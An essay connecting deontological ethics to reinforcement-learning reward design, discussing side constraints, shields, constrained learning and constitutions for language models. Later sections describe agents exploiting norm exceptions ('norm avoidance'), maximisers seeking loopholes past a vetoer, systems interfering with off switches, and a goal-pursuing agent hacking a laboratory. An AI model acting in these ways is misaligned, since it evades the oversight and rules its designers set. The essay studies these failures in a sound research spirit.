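Suppose one courier robot can stop another from crossing two gardens, but only by crossing a garden itself. If a trespass is equally bad whoever commits it, the first robot should cross. To forbid this, each robot's ranking must give more weight to that robot's own trespasses. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defends a ranking of this kind. He thinks each of us should care more about minimising our own broken promises than about minimising broken promises in general.

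Reinforcement learning usually builds in this agent-relativity, because a robot's reward depends on its own actions. A designer can accidentally remove it by giving a whole fleet one shared reward that penalizes every robot's trespasses. Each robot then has a reason to trespass when doing so prevents two trespasses by others.

Some philosophers deny that the ranking must differ between agents. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology give everyone the same aims, such as the aim that nobody breaks a promise in order to prevent other people from breaking theirs. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, also argues that agent-neutral value is consistent with constraints. Portmore finds it deeply implausible that anyone must have an aim like the one Dougherty describes. Such an aim would also be awkward to write as a reward,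 because the penalty would depend on why the robot crossed, and the state and action may not show this.

Making a ranking relative to the agent may not be enough to capture a duty. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, discusses a case in which you have sent a trolley towards five people in order to kill them. You now stand on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man to his death. Pushing him would reduce the number of murders you commit from five to one, yet it seems wrong. To match this verdict, a ranking based on murders would have to be relative to the time as well as the agent, counting the killing you are about to do as worse than the killings you have already set in motion.

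### Theories that fit no ranking

Brown tests how far the recipe can go. He represents a moral theory by a function that takes an agent i and a finite set A of possible worlds the agent could bring about, and returns the set Rᵢ(A) of worlds it would be right to choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that Rᵢ(A) always contains the top-ranked members of A and nothing else. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

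- **Agent neutrality.** Rᵢ(A) is the same for every agent.
- **No moral dilemmas.** Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The proof constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds. World y counts as at least as good as world x if y is right when only x and y are available. Since dilemmas are impossible, every pair can be ranked. Dominance then ensures that these pairwise rankings contain no cycles.

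Side constraints violate agent neutrality, so Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and an agent rather than worlds alone. He objects that many such rankings fit the same theory. The theory's verdicts never depend on whether my position in one world is better than yours in another, so we can rank those positions either way. He concludes that no single thing deserves the name "the good". This matters for defining consequentialism but hardly matters to a designer, who needs only one workable reward per robot, even if many others would work as well.

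The condition about dilemmas matters more in practice. If an absolutist has made two conflicting promises, every option may be wrong. No reward can reproduce this verdict in an ordinary finite MDP with discounting, because some policy is always optimal. Brown thinks moral dilemmas are implausible, so he counts their exclusion as a point in favour of consequentialism.

Brown argues that leaving some worlds unranked does not make room for dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Even when neither of two options is at least as good as the other, an option is one of the best if no alternative is better than it, and a consequentialist must permit it. Suppose a host promises to show a tourist one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If no sight is more impressive, he has kept his promise, even if nobody can compare the cathedral with Stonehenge.

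Theories that require only a good enough result violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best alternative would. An act that produces 80 units is wrong if the alternatives produce 100 and 120. If an alternative that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the same act becomes right. Similarly, the courier with a safety margin starts using a riskier road when roadworks close a safer one that it wasn't using.

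An MDP can accommodate such theories more easily than Brown's model can. The state determines which actions are available, so the designer can reward taking the same road differently depending on whether the safer road is open. Brown rejects a ranking that changes with the alternatives, for the same reason he rejects one that changes with the agent. A Markov reward, however, only has to be fixed for each state and action.

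### From rankings to expected value

Brown sets uncertainty aside by assuming that each act has one definite outcome. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, consider representing moral theories by expected value, which a learner needs to act under uncertainty. Such a representation must rank gambles as well as outcomes, and the ranking must satisfy independence and continuity.

Dreier's recipe can remove some apparent violations of these axioms. Suppose two customers have equal claims to the first delivery. Instead of leaving the robot to randomise its choice, the designer can make a coin toss a separate action and record it in the state. "Ann was served first after a fair toss" and "Ann was served first because the robot favours her" are then different outcomes, which can have different rewards.

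This approach does not work for the 5 per cent cap on stumbles. A designer can include the risk of a single delivery in its outcome and penalise the robot for taking that risk. But under the cap, whether a 10 per cent risk is acceptable today depends on how often the robot would have taken the road if chance had gone differently, which is not part of what happened.

### Breaking one promise to keep two

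The disagreement between duties and rankings is sharpest when only one agent is involved. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, imagines that Sylvia has made equally important promises to César, Asha and Beth. César's is due now and the others next week. Through an unforeseen complication, she can keep her promise to César or her promises to Asha and Beth, but not all three. Several rules would forbid her to break a promise merely to help *other* people keep theirs, yet they give different verdicts here:

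| Rule | Verdict on Sylvia |
|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Whatever she does is wrong |
| Never break a promise if you are able to keep them all | No verdict |
| Minimise your own broken promises overall | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, minimise the promises you break at that moment | Keep the promise to César |

Deontologists are divided about such cases. Nozick's side constraint, as usually read, forbids breaking the promise to César. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* defends the opposite view, that we have a duty to commit a smaller number of rights violations now if that is the only way to avoid committing more later. Portmore agrees about promises. In his example, Joe has promised to help three friends move house and can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. It seems that Joe should break his promise to Mark.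 But if breaking it would only enable David to keep *David's* promises to Bill and Frank, it seems that Joe should help Mark. Portmore infers that what matters in these cases is agents' special responsibility for their own promises.

Hammerton objects that Sylvia gets no advice from the two non-maximising rules at the top of the table, not even to avoid breaking all three promises. A designer could add a rule to minimise breaches and give it priority whenever the rules conflict, but then the original ban would make no difference to any verdict. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, examines the problem from the side of constraints. As Hammerton reports her view, when someone must break either one promise now or two, both options are wrong, but the balance of moral reasons still favours breaking one, and guilt about doing so is appropriate. Hammerton objects that this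 separates what is right from what one ought to do. He also doubts that guilt is always appropriate at the moment of the breach. If Sylvia recklessly overpromised but has already confessed, made amends and been forgiven, she seems to have nothing left to feel guilty about when she breaks a promise.

### When a summed penalty recommends a breach

Suppose the courier has made promises like Sylvia's and loses M for each one it breaks. Let B(s) be the smallest expected number of later breaches the robot can achieve from state s, with discounting. If breaking today's promise leads to state b and keeping it leads to state k, and earnings are equal, the robot breaks it when

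1 + γB(b) < γB(k).

If the robot can keep today's promise and every later one, B(k) is 0 and the inequality cannot hold. The paradox therefore arises only when later breaches are unavoidable if the robot keeps today's promise, as with the map update. In the simplest case, keeping today's promise guarantees two breaches tomorrow, and breaking it prevents both. The condition is then 2γ > 1, so the robot breaks today's promise at any discount factor above 0.5.

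The robot's choice depends on the delay, not on the size of the penalty, because M cancels out. If each step is a day and γ = 0.9, two breaches six days away count as 1.06 breaches today, and two breaches seven days away count as 0.96. The robot would therefore let César down to keep two promises due in six days, but not two due in seven. The discount factor was chosen to make learning work, but it also determines the answer to a moral question, which nobody intended.

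Sometimes the later breaches are avoidable but the agent will commit them anyway. Portmore thinks such an agent should keep today's promise, because its best option is to keep this one and the later ones too. Whether a robot does this during training depends on its algorithm, and two standard ones differ. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth if the robot behaves optimally afterwards. SARSA estimates it from how the robot actually behaves, including the random moves it makes to explore. Suppose keeping today's promise commits the robot to forty small errands tomorrow, and its random moves will spoil about two of them. Q-learning gives a higher value to keeping the promise, while SARSA gives a higher value to breaking it because its estimate includes the spoiled errands.

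### Four ways to protect today's promise

A designer who wants the side constraint can try **a penalty that falls over time**. Suppose the penalty is M on the first day and shrinks by a factor λ each day, and the robot can break at most two promises a day. Today's penalty outweighs all later ones together if

2γλ/(1 − γλ) < 1,

which requires γλ to be below one third. With γ = 0.9, λ can be 0.37. But a penalty that starts at 10,000 is then only about 3.5 after eight days, and the robot will break a promise for an extra reward of 4. The penalty protects today's promise by making next week's nearly worthless.

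Resetting the weights every day avoids the decline. Each morning the robot gives full weight to breaches on that day and a small weight to all later ones. This is the time-relative ranking that the footbridge case seemed to require, but it makes the robot's preferences change from one day to the next. On Monday it prefers breaking one promise on Tuesday to breaking two on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the reverse. No single ranking of weeks fits both preferences, and on Monday the robot has a reason to prevent itself from acting on Tuesday's preference.

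Ending the episode at the first breach also protects today's promise. The robot loses M at once if it breaks the promise, but at most γM in penalties tomorrow if it keeps it, because nothing after the first breach counts. It therefore keeps today's promise however many breaches will follow. But apart from any further earnings, the advantage of keeping it is only (1 − γ)M. With M = 1,000 and γ = 0.999, this advantage is 1, so a slightly more profitable breach could reverse the robot's preference. A robot trained this way also learns nothing about how to behave after a breach, although a real courier still has other promises to keep.

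**Exempting unavoidable breaches**, the remedy in the case of the map update, works here too, because Sylvia can no longer keep the other two promises once she has kept César's. But a robot could then overpromise without penalty. Hammerton notes a similar gap in the rule about minimising breaches at each moment, which does not forbid failing to prevent a breach tomorrow when prevention would be easy. The designer can close the gap by giving unavoidable breaches a smaller penalty instead of none. If the penalty is 100 for an avoidable breach and 10 for an unavoidable one, then with γ = 0.9 the robot loses 18 by keeping its promise to César and 100 by breaking it. It would break the promise only to prevent at least twelve breaches the next day, so the constraint now has a threshold. The reward also now depends on what the robot *could* have done, which the designer has to work out for each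 environment.

Killing cases also raise the question of when to apply the penalty. Portmore discusses Frances Kamm's example of an agent who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he now shoots someone else and places the body over it. Shooting seems wrong, even though he would then have killed one person instead of five. Portmore replies that the constraint forbids treating people as mere means, and that the agent already did this to the five when he planted the bomb. In an MDP, this corresponds to applying the penalty when the agent acts rather than when the victim dies. The agent has already incurred the penalty for planting the bomb, and shooting would add another.

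But with only that penalty, the agent would have no reason to defuse the bomb harmlessly. The designer can add a smaller penalty d for each death. If the penalty for a deed is M and discounting is negligible, the total penalty is M + d for shooting and 5d for letting the bomb explode, so the agent won't shoot as long as M is greater than 4d. This also gives the intuitive verdict on the footbridge without making the ranking relative to time.

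### The reason an act is wrong

A reward that matches every verdict may still misrepresent why an act is wrong. Portmore acknowledges that a ranking can copy an absolute side constraint by giving one aim strict priority over all others. But murder would then be wrong because avoiding it is the most important aim, whereas on the side-constraint view, murder is something we may not do in pursuit of any aim.

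Muñoz argues that consequentialising also undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. Consequentialism appeals to people because it seems that bringing about the best outcome could never be wrong. He thinks this is compelling only if acting is simply producing an outcome. To test the idea, he imagines a villain who can make people vanish. In one case, five people will vanish unless the villain makes a sixth vanish. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one. If the villain saves the five in both cases, the effects are the same, but in the first case he kills someone and in the second he lets someone die.

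If acting is only producing outcomes, these two acts do not differ. A consequentialiser who ranks the killing lower must therefore admit that an act can also respond to something in the situation, such as someone's right or an earlier promise. But then these features of the situation might themselves be reasons, and they might make it wrong to produce the best outcome. The philosopher Mark Schroeder makes a related point against Portmore's earlier work, arguing that once "best" means "best relative to this agent", the theory no longer preserves the attractive idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best state of affairs.

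Other critics object that an agent-relative ranking makes morality self-indulgent, because the agent seems to care about keeping their own hands clean and not about the victim. Portmore answers that the ranking can rest on the victim's status. On his view, people have a value that calls for respect, respect requires us to aim not to treat them as mere means, and this aim determines the ranking. In his example, you have poisoned one person, Yasmin has poisoned two, and you have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. Someone who cared only about keeping their own hands clean would save their own victim. Portmore's theory allows you to save Yasmin's two, since you have already wronged your victim and cannot undo that.

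His answer requires him to reject Kant's claim that the dignity of persons has no equivalent. He accepts this because the claim would forbid using one person as a mere means even to save billions.

Muñoz's objection is weaker against a designer than against a moral philosopher. A Markov reward can differ between two actions that lead to the same next state, and the state can record a promise or a refusal. A designer can therefore reward appropriate responses to a situation without believing that outcomes are all that matter. But a standard learner still adds these rewards to the others it expects, so a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the reward for keeping a promise.

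### Rightness has no degrees

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral concept a reward could stand for. They distinguish deontic concepts, such as right, wrong and permissible, from evaluative ones, such as good and bad, and from reasons for or against an act. Rewards have degrees, as do goodness and the strength of reasons. But on the standard view they present, an act is either right or wrong, and rightness has no degrees. They conclude that a reward can stand for goodness or for reasons, but not for permissibility.

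A single number is a crude measure even of goodness or reasons. Smoking a cigarette is good in that it gives pleasure and bad in that it harms health, but a scalar reward contains only the total. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that reasons of different kinds, such as promises and harms, are numbers that we can always add up. Using several reward functions would help with the first problem, but a fixed order of priority among them would not capture how moral reasons change in importance from case to case.

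A reward can be used to define rightness for actions and policies. An action is right, relative to a reward, if it belongs to an optimal policy. Rightness then depends entirely on the reward the designer chose. In a toy problem called "Cake or Death", one state has a reward of 3 for killing three people. By this definition, killing them is the right act in that state, which suggests that the reward does not represent a sensible morality.

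Their argument from degrees does not rule out a reward with only two values. A reward of 0 for each permitted action and −1 for each forbidden one expresses a plain ban, and it marks whether each action is permitted. Differences of degree arise only when the robot adds up its rewards, because three breaches then count as worse than one.

Once the reward includes earnings, optimality is too strict a test of permissibility. The back road, at 5, is worse than the main road, at 6, but taking it is not wrong. Consequentialists face the same problem with acts that are permitted but not best, and Portmore adds a second ranking to his theory to allow for such acts.

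For a ban on actions, a designer can still use a combined reward to tell which actions are permitted by checking how far each action's return falls below the best possible. Suppose γ = 0.95, the courier's task rewards range from 5 to 10, a forbidden action subtracts a further 250, and a permitted action is always available. If the robot takes a permitted action now and acts optimally afterwards, its return is at most (10 − 5)/0.05 = 100 below the best possible. If it takes a forbidden action, its return is at least 250 − 100 = 150 below. An action is therefore forbidden exactly when its shortfall exceeds 100. The reward function alone does not specify this cut-off, so the designer has to state it separately.

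This method fails for accidents. If the designer penalises only actual stumbles, the expected reward of the fence path falls in proportion to the risk p, with no jump at the point where the risk becomes impermissible. A robot can calculate from this reward that a 6 per cent risk carries twice the expected penalty of a 3 per cent risk, but not whether either is allowed.

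## Whether ethics should be kept separate from the task reward

If a designer has to add a separate cut-off to distinguish forbidden actions from unprofitable ones, the reward no longer contains all of the ethics. Many researchers go further and recommend keeping the rules separate from the task from the start. For the courier, one file would list the reward for each delivery and another would list where it may not drive. But separation can mean at least three things, and the theorems about rewards support them to different degrees.

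### Specification, optimisation and execution

Separation in *specification* means that the designer writes the rules and the task as two documents or signals. It doesn't specify how the robot learns from them. The machine that tracks the owner's permission is separate only in this sense, because the designer adds its penalties to the courier's task reward and the robot learns from the total.

Separation in *optimisation* means the learner treats the ethical signal as a limit or a higher-priority objective instead of adding it to the task reward. Constrained MDPs and ranked rewards work this way.

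Separation in *execution* means that a filter, called a shield, removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses. At the garden gate, a shielded courier can only take the road, however much reward it would get for crossing the garden.

The expressivity results mainly support keeping ethics separate from the task reward during optimisation. No single Markov reward expresses both the 5 per cent cap on stumbles and the goal of high earnings, but two Markov rewards and a threshold do. Separate limits even help with the rule that the robot must cross both gardens or neither. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it crosses at the first and second gates. The designer can define two extra rewards, with returns q₁ − q₂ and q₂ − q₁, and require both returns to be at least 0. The only deterministic policies that meet these limits are crossing at both gates and crossing at neither. However, a robot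 that tosses a fresh coin at each gate also meets the limits, and it breaks the rule on half its rounds.

Specifying the ethical reward separately from the task reward does not by itself avoid the negative theorems. If the designer adds the two Markov rewards with fixed weights, the total is a single Markov reward, and the theorems all apply to it.

The results do not favour filters either. A filter that looks only at the current state allows some actions in each state and removes the rest. Skalse and Abate showed that a Markov reward can express exactly these rules on the strict reading of test 2. A filter cannot enforce "both or neither" unless it remembers the first gate, and with the same memory a reward could express the rule too. A filter's advantages are practical. It works from the start of training, and the designer doesn't have to decide how to rank forbidden policies, because even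 a half-trained robot can't carry them out.

### What a designer gains

One advantage of separation is that the designer can change the task without revising the rules. If the company starts paying 50 for urgent parcels, the general bound on the penalty rises from 80 to 880, whereas a filter that bans crossing needs no change. (Rules about what must remain possible are harder to reuse, because they depend on each town's gates.)

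Separate signals also make trade-offs visible. With a penalty of 100, the courier that crosses a garden on one delivery in 200 scores about 5.5 per delivery. A courier that divides its time between the main road and the back road and never trespasses gets about the same score. Only a separate count of trespasses distinguishes the two. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) extend this criticism to reward-based machine ethics in general, arguing that compressing many moral considerations into one signal can hide trade-offs and encourage agents to game the signal.

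Keeping the rules separate from the task also lets an outside body inspect them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an autonomous taxi whose stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police, each supply a model of the norms and their exceptions. The models evaluate the taxi's actions during training, and the developers can then remove them from the finished vehicle to keep the stakeholders' information private. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the models to find out which norms applied at the time, without needing to know how much the taxi earned per fare. Restraining bolts divide the work similarly, since the authority that writes the rules doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

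Finally, a filter rules out a forbidden action regardless of the task reward, whereas a finite penalty always implies some acceptable level of risk. This advantage is smaller for accidents, because a filter that blocks risky routes also needs a risk threshold.

### Learning what to filter out

A filter needs a list of permitted actions, and writing one by hand for every state is laborious. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have the agent compile the list by watching others. If all the agents it observes take the same action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each one as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

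They tested this in a simulated supermarket whose norms included bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and leaving a cart unattended. In one task, the agent had to find the shopping baskets from anywhere on a grid of 437 squares. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had a decision to make. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training, and it broke no norms while learning. An ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. When the task was a full shopping list, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

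The demonstrator in the basket task, however, was an ordinary reinforcement learner. Scheutz and Little gave it a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets, −1 for each step and −50 for each norm violation. The second agent's clean record therefore depended on a first agent that had broken norms while learning from a scalar reward. This would matter less with human demonstrators, who already know most supermarket norms.

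The method also can't distinguish norms from conveniences. Alcaraz points out that people who visit the tenth floor usually take the lift, but nobody is obliged to. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their agent may mistake the best action for an obligatory one. They also assume that every action has its intended effect. If someone pushes the agent onto a square that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action there and no way to determine how to get back.

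Filters suit prohibitions better than positive duties. Removing actions can stop a robot from pushing someone into a river, but it doesn't teach the robot to rescue someone who has fallen in. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* handles prohibitions and duties separately. Its test case is a robot that delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge, where people also walk and sometimes fall off. A reasoning unit derives obligations from morally relevant facts, using rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and an order of priority for conflicts. A shield enforces the prohibition on pushing, and a separate neural network learns how to carry out rescues.

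This robot starts without the rules. If it drives past a drowning person, a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders, tells the robot that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the corresponding rule. In initial experiments, the robot learned its obligations from such feedback and acted on them. The rescue network still learns by reinforcement, so this part of the ethics has its own reward, separate from the one for deliveries.

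Keeping ethics in a separate module does not guarantee a side constraint in Nozick's sense. If the judge teaches the robot that rescue has priority, the robot may push one person off the bridge to save another, and the thesis describes this as arguably sound moral reasoning.

Alcaraz raises another problem for shields that check only the next action. Suppose the courier robot can enter a lane whose only exits lead through gardens. Entering the lane breaks no rule, so the shield allows it, and the robot then has no permitted way out. Because it has never learned to compare violations, it can't tell which exit does the least harm. A robot that estimates future violations could stay out of the lane, or choose the less harmful exit if it ended up there.

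Ghasemi and Crowley propose using a filter only for the strictest rules. A "deontic guard" first removes actions that break non-negotiable constraints. A router then selects either a policy based on stable virtues or one that aims at good outcomes, depending on the situation. They think rule-based methods alone are brittle when situations are ambiguous or norms change. The design is a conceptual sketch they have not yet tested, and they leave open whether its learned parts would reduce the ethics to one scalar again.

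### Improving a policy under a logical constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the task as a reward but write the norm as a formula in a logic of probability and time, partly because of the expressivity results. Their example is a home care robot rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly. The household expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days, and doesn't mind if the person lingers over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think a reward that balances all this would be full of pitfalls.

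A typical formula requires the robot to reach a goal, without entering a hazard first, with probability at least λ. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it

1. calculates the probability of satisfying the formula after each available action,
2. discards the actions for which this probability is below λ, and
3. switches to the most rewarding of the remaining actions if that improves the policy.

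The algorithm stops when changing the action in any single state no longer helps. The result is only a local optimum, because a better policy may differ in several states. To escape local optima, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random. On a grid with six states and a requirement to avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.85, at best 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Brute-force search can solve a problem this small, so the low success rate suggests that larger problems will be hard.

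The algorithm can also break the norm it is meant to protect. Suppose the courier must eventually return to the depot with probability at least 0.9. Its current policy is to drive from the gate to the depot, and from a well-paid café stop back to the gate. The algorithm tests a change that would send it from the gate to the café instead. Under the current policy, the courier is certain to reach the depot from the café by way of the gate, so the change passes the test. It also increases the reward. But with the change in place, the courier shuttles between the gate and the café forever and never returns to the depot. The algorithm should recalculate the probability under the *changed* policy before accepting it.

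Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, so their method would also miss the best policy under the 5 per cent cap, which tosses a coin to decide whether to take the fence path. This restriction comes from their choice of algorithm, not from writing the norm as a formula.

Their work also shows how hard it is to keep rewards out of the ethics completely. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever it does in every optimal course of action, and deciding which courses are optimal requires some measure of value. An obligation therefore implies a second, hidden reward, and the agent maximises its task reward among the policies that are best by the hidden one. They suspect that for some formulas this hidden reward cannot be Markov and would have to score whole histories. But the designer would need the formula to decide which histories should score well, so the hidden reward would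 add nothing.

### A benchmark on which the weighted sum won

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that constrained learners behaved less ethically than learners that maximise a weighted sum. One might expect the reverse if keeping ethics separate during optimisation is better in principle. Their benchmark has 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts or stops it at the cost of fewer lives. The agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push people, and it earns a task reward for reaching a goal square. The environment reports moral violations separately.

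Rosen and colleagues rank the norms in each scenario and turn the ranking into weights. The lowest norm gets a weight of 1. For each higher norm, they add one to the combined weight of all the norms below it and multiply the result by 100, so the weights go 1, 200, 20,200 and so on. The moral score is the weighted average of how well the agent follows each norm.

In one scenario, the agent can let five people die, pull a lever so that three die instead, or push one person onto the track to save the five. If the norm against causing harm personally ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, pulling the lever scores 0.997, doing nothing scores 0.995 and pushing scores 0.004. Pushing scores far below the other two options, but saving two lives by pulling the lever adds only 0.002 to the score for doing nothing. The score also only approximates strict priority, because an agent that usually pulls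 the lever but pushes the person once in a thousand runs scores 0.996, still higher than doing nothing.

The researchers trained four kinds of agent and compared them with one that acted at random. One agent received only the task reward, and another received the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost. The other two used constrained methods, which maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a threshold. The agent with the combined reward had the highest moral score in all 14 reported comparisons. Of the constrained methods, CPO beat the random agent in 12 of the 14, and the other, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, beat it in only one.

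This is good evidence that a designer can specify ethics separately, train on a summed reward and get better moral scores than with standard constrained methods. It is weaker evidence against constraints in general. All the learners that took ethics into account received the moral cost as one number, weighted by the same ranking as the final score. The summed reward favored every reduction in this cost, while a constrained method doesn't favor further reductions once the cost is below the threshold. That difference probably matters a lot in dilemmas where someone will be hurt whatever the agent does. The moral score also doesn't measure how well the agents did at their task.

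For prohibitions on actions, the cost signal counts only the first violation in each episode, a flaw that would affect any learner. An agent that has already pushed one person therefore incurs no further cost under that norm for pushing a second, although it may still incur a cost under the norm of minimising deaths. Neufeld and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting their automata after each violation.

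### Obeying a norm by making it lapse

Rules kept separate from the reward can still be the wrong rules, or have exceptions that an agent learns to exploit. Alcaraz's taxi estimates future violations and future reward separately, and uses reward only to choose among the actions with the fewest expected violations. One of its norms forbids speeding unless the taxi is late, which is defined in the model as having a passenger in the evening.

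In one version of the environment, the taxi receives no time penalty until it has picked up a passenger. The trained taxi waited until evening, when it was allowed to drive fast, instead of going straight to the passenger. It earned the maximum reward of 140.5 and committed no violations. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, meaning that the agent brings about an exception so that it no longer has to comply. Some people did the same during the COVID-19 lockdowns when they adopted a dog partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

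Some people benefit from an exception without trying to avoid the norm, such as those who already had a dog. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the agent was responsible for the exception. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the norm more likely to lapse than another available action would have. If a responsible agent then fails to do what the norm required, the failure counts against it even though it is not a violation. The agent has to remember its responsibility between steps, so this remedy needs an augmented state as well as ranked objectives.

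Alcaraz compared three versions of the remedy in six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule, so it can gain by waiting for more passengers and then speeding. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases, and the three versions did so in four, five and six. The two more successful versions need to be told which states count as achieving a goal. They use this information to prefer whichever route to a goal best complies with the norms. Only the version that got all six cases right also lets the agent cause a norm to lapse on a compliant route to another goal. The cases are deterministic and Alcaraz defined correct behaviour, so the results mainly show that the algorithms implement that definition.

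A single scalar reward would probably have done no worse, since a taxi with a large penalty for speeding would have the same reason to wait for the evening. The problem lies in the rule about exceptions, so every method that enforces that rule has the same problem.

### The case for absolute constraints

The arguments for separation so far have concerned good engineering. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that absolute constraints would also make advanced AI systems safer, whether or not absolutism is the right moral theory. Suppose an AI system plans to kill millions of innocent people. Either its makers would want this on reflection, or its goals differ from theirs. The second is far more likely, so a ban on mass killing will almost always improve the system's behaviour, even if the system has calculated that killing would do more good.

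Constraints could also help people keep control of a system. Many researchers have tried to build an agent that is indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch, which requires shutting down and carrying on to have equal value for the agent. Barrington's agent doesn't need this balance because it has a duty not to interfere with the switch and a duty to comply if someone presses it, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

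Barrington deals with risk by rounding each action's expected weight. Suppose a trespass has a weight of −1 and the courier robot rounds to the nearest tenth. A 4 per cent risk of trespass then rounds to zero, so the robot may take it to earn more, but a 10 per cent risk still counts as −0.1. If the only two routes have risks of 9 and 10 per cent, both round to −0.1, and the robot picks the one that pays more. Rounding avoids the main problem with strict priority but leaves a sharp boundary at 5 per cent. To stop small risks from adding up, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, which requires the state to record past risks.

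An agent that rounds small risks to zero violates a principle closely related to independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, with one of its hundred chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. If not, it will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but a 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger. Yet he should not pull it if he knows that the loaded chamber is in line, nor if he knows that it isn't. Barrington concludes that such agents do not maximise expected value.

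They can nonetheless maximise a scalar reward, and one of Barrington's two training methods relies on this. For example, a painkiller might cure headaches but have a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary reward penalises the system when the patient dies, while Barrington's penalises it for prescribing the drug at all, even when the patient recovers. Barrington's reward therefore measures whether the agent acted as it should, rather than how well things turned out. Like a penalty for taking the fence path at all, it is a Markov reward, because the risk depends only on the state and the action.

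Barrington's other method uses two modules. A maximiser searches for actions with high reward, and a vetoer refuses any action with an unacceptable risk. The maximiser learns to stop proposing actions that the vetoer will refuse. But a veto is just another obstacle to the maximiser, which has as much incentive to find harmful proposals that the vetoer mistakenly accepts as to avoid those it refuses. Barrington acknowledges that a constrained system will have an incentive to look for loopholes, so the designer must state the duties precisely and train the system well.

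### Why deontological AI may be unsafe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is less optimistic. An AI system can follow a plausible moral theory and still endanger people, or be harmless without being moral. For example, an abusive chatbot is safe if only a few researchers can use it and they know to ignore its insults. D'Alessandro argues that safety should come first when it conflicts with morality and the possible harm is catastrophic, because human extinction can't be undone as precautions usually can. People may also have good reasons to preserve humanity that are nonmoral or come from loyalty to their own species.

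People have a further reason not to defer to a system that claims to be acting morally. To trust its verdict, they would have to be confident that its rules are correct, that training instilled them, that the system applies them properly, and that its shortcuts are accurate when it can't apply the rules directly. If these conditions are independent and people are 90 per cent sure of each, they should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four hold.

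D'Alessandro's concern also applies to standard versions of deontology, including moderate and contractualist ones. Anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, shows how a rule that sounds protective could become dangerous. Some philosophers defend this view by arguing that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, and that nobody can consent to being born. A powerful system that accepted this argument might try to stop people from having children.

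Whether the system would interfere depends on the form of the rule. A side constraint forbids the system to create a person without consent, but gives it no reason to stop others from having children. The danger comes from treating the rule as a goal of minimising violations, or from a moderate view that permits some harm to prevent much more. Nozick's distinction between side constraints and goals therefore matters for safety as well as for moral theory. A list of limits on the system's own acts can be incomplete, but it doesn't by itself give the system a reason to enforce those limits on others.

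Barrington and D'Alessandro disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barrington recommends a few absolute bans chosen for safety, while D'Alessandro warns against relying on a full deontological theory to keep people safe. A designer could accept both arguments and use a short list of bans on acts such as mass killing or disabling an off switch. Such bans can still do harm in unforeseen cases, since a courier that may never enter a garden can't swerve into one to avoid a child.

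### Language models and written principles

With language models, it is easy to specify ethics separately from the task reward, because developers can write the principles in ordinary language, in a document often called a constitution. For each principle, they face Nozick's choice between a constraint and a goal. "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" is a constraint on what the model may do, and the model can always comply by refusing. "Prevent people from making biological weapons" sets a goal, which an agent with internet access might pursue by breaking into a laboratory's computers.

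The constitution a model is trained on can improve one kind of safety while worsening another. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned several models on three constitutions, which described a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent and a generic helpful and harmless agent. They tested for ordinary unsafe behaviour, such as misinformation and illegal advice, and for behaviour that would threaten humanity if the system were much more powerful. Making a model consistently subordinate to human authorities substantially reduced the second kind of risk. But it also made the model more likely to behave badly in ordinary ways when a user deliberately tried to make it do so, since a model that defers to people has less basis for refusing them.

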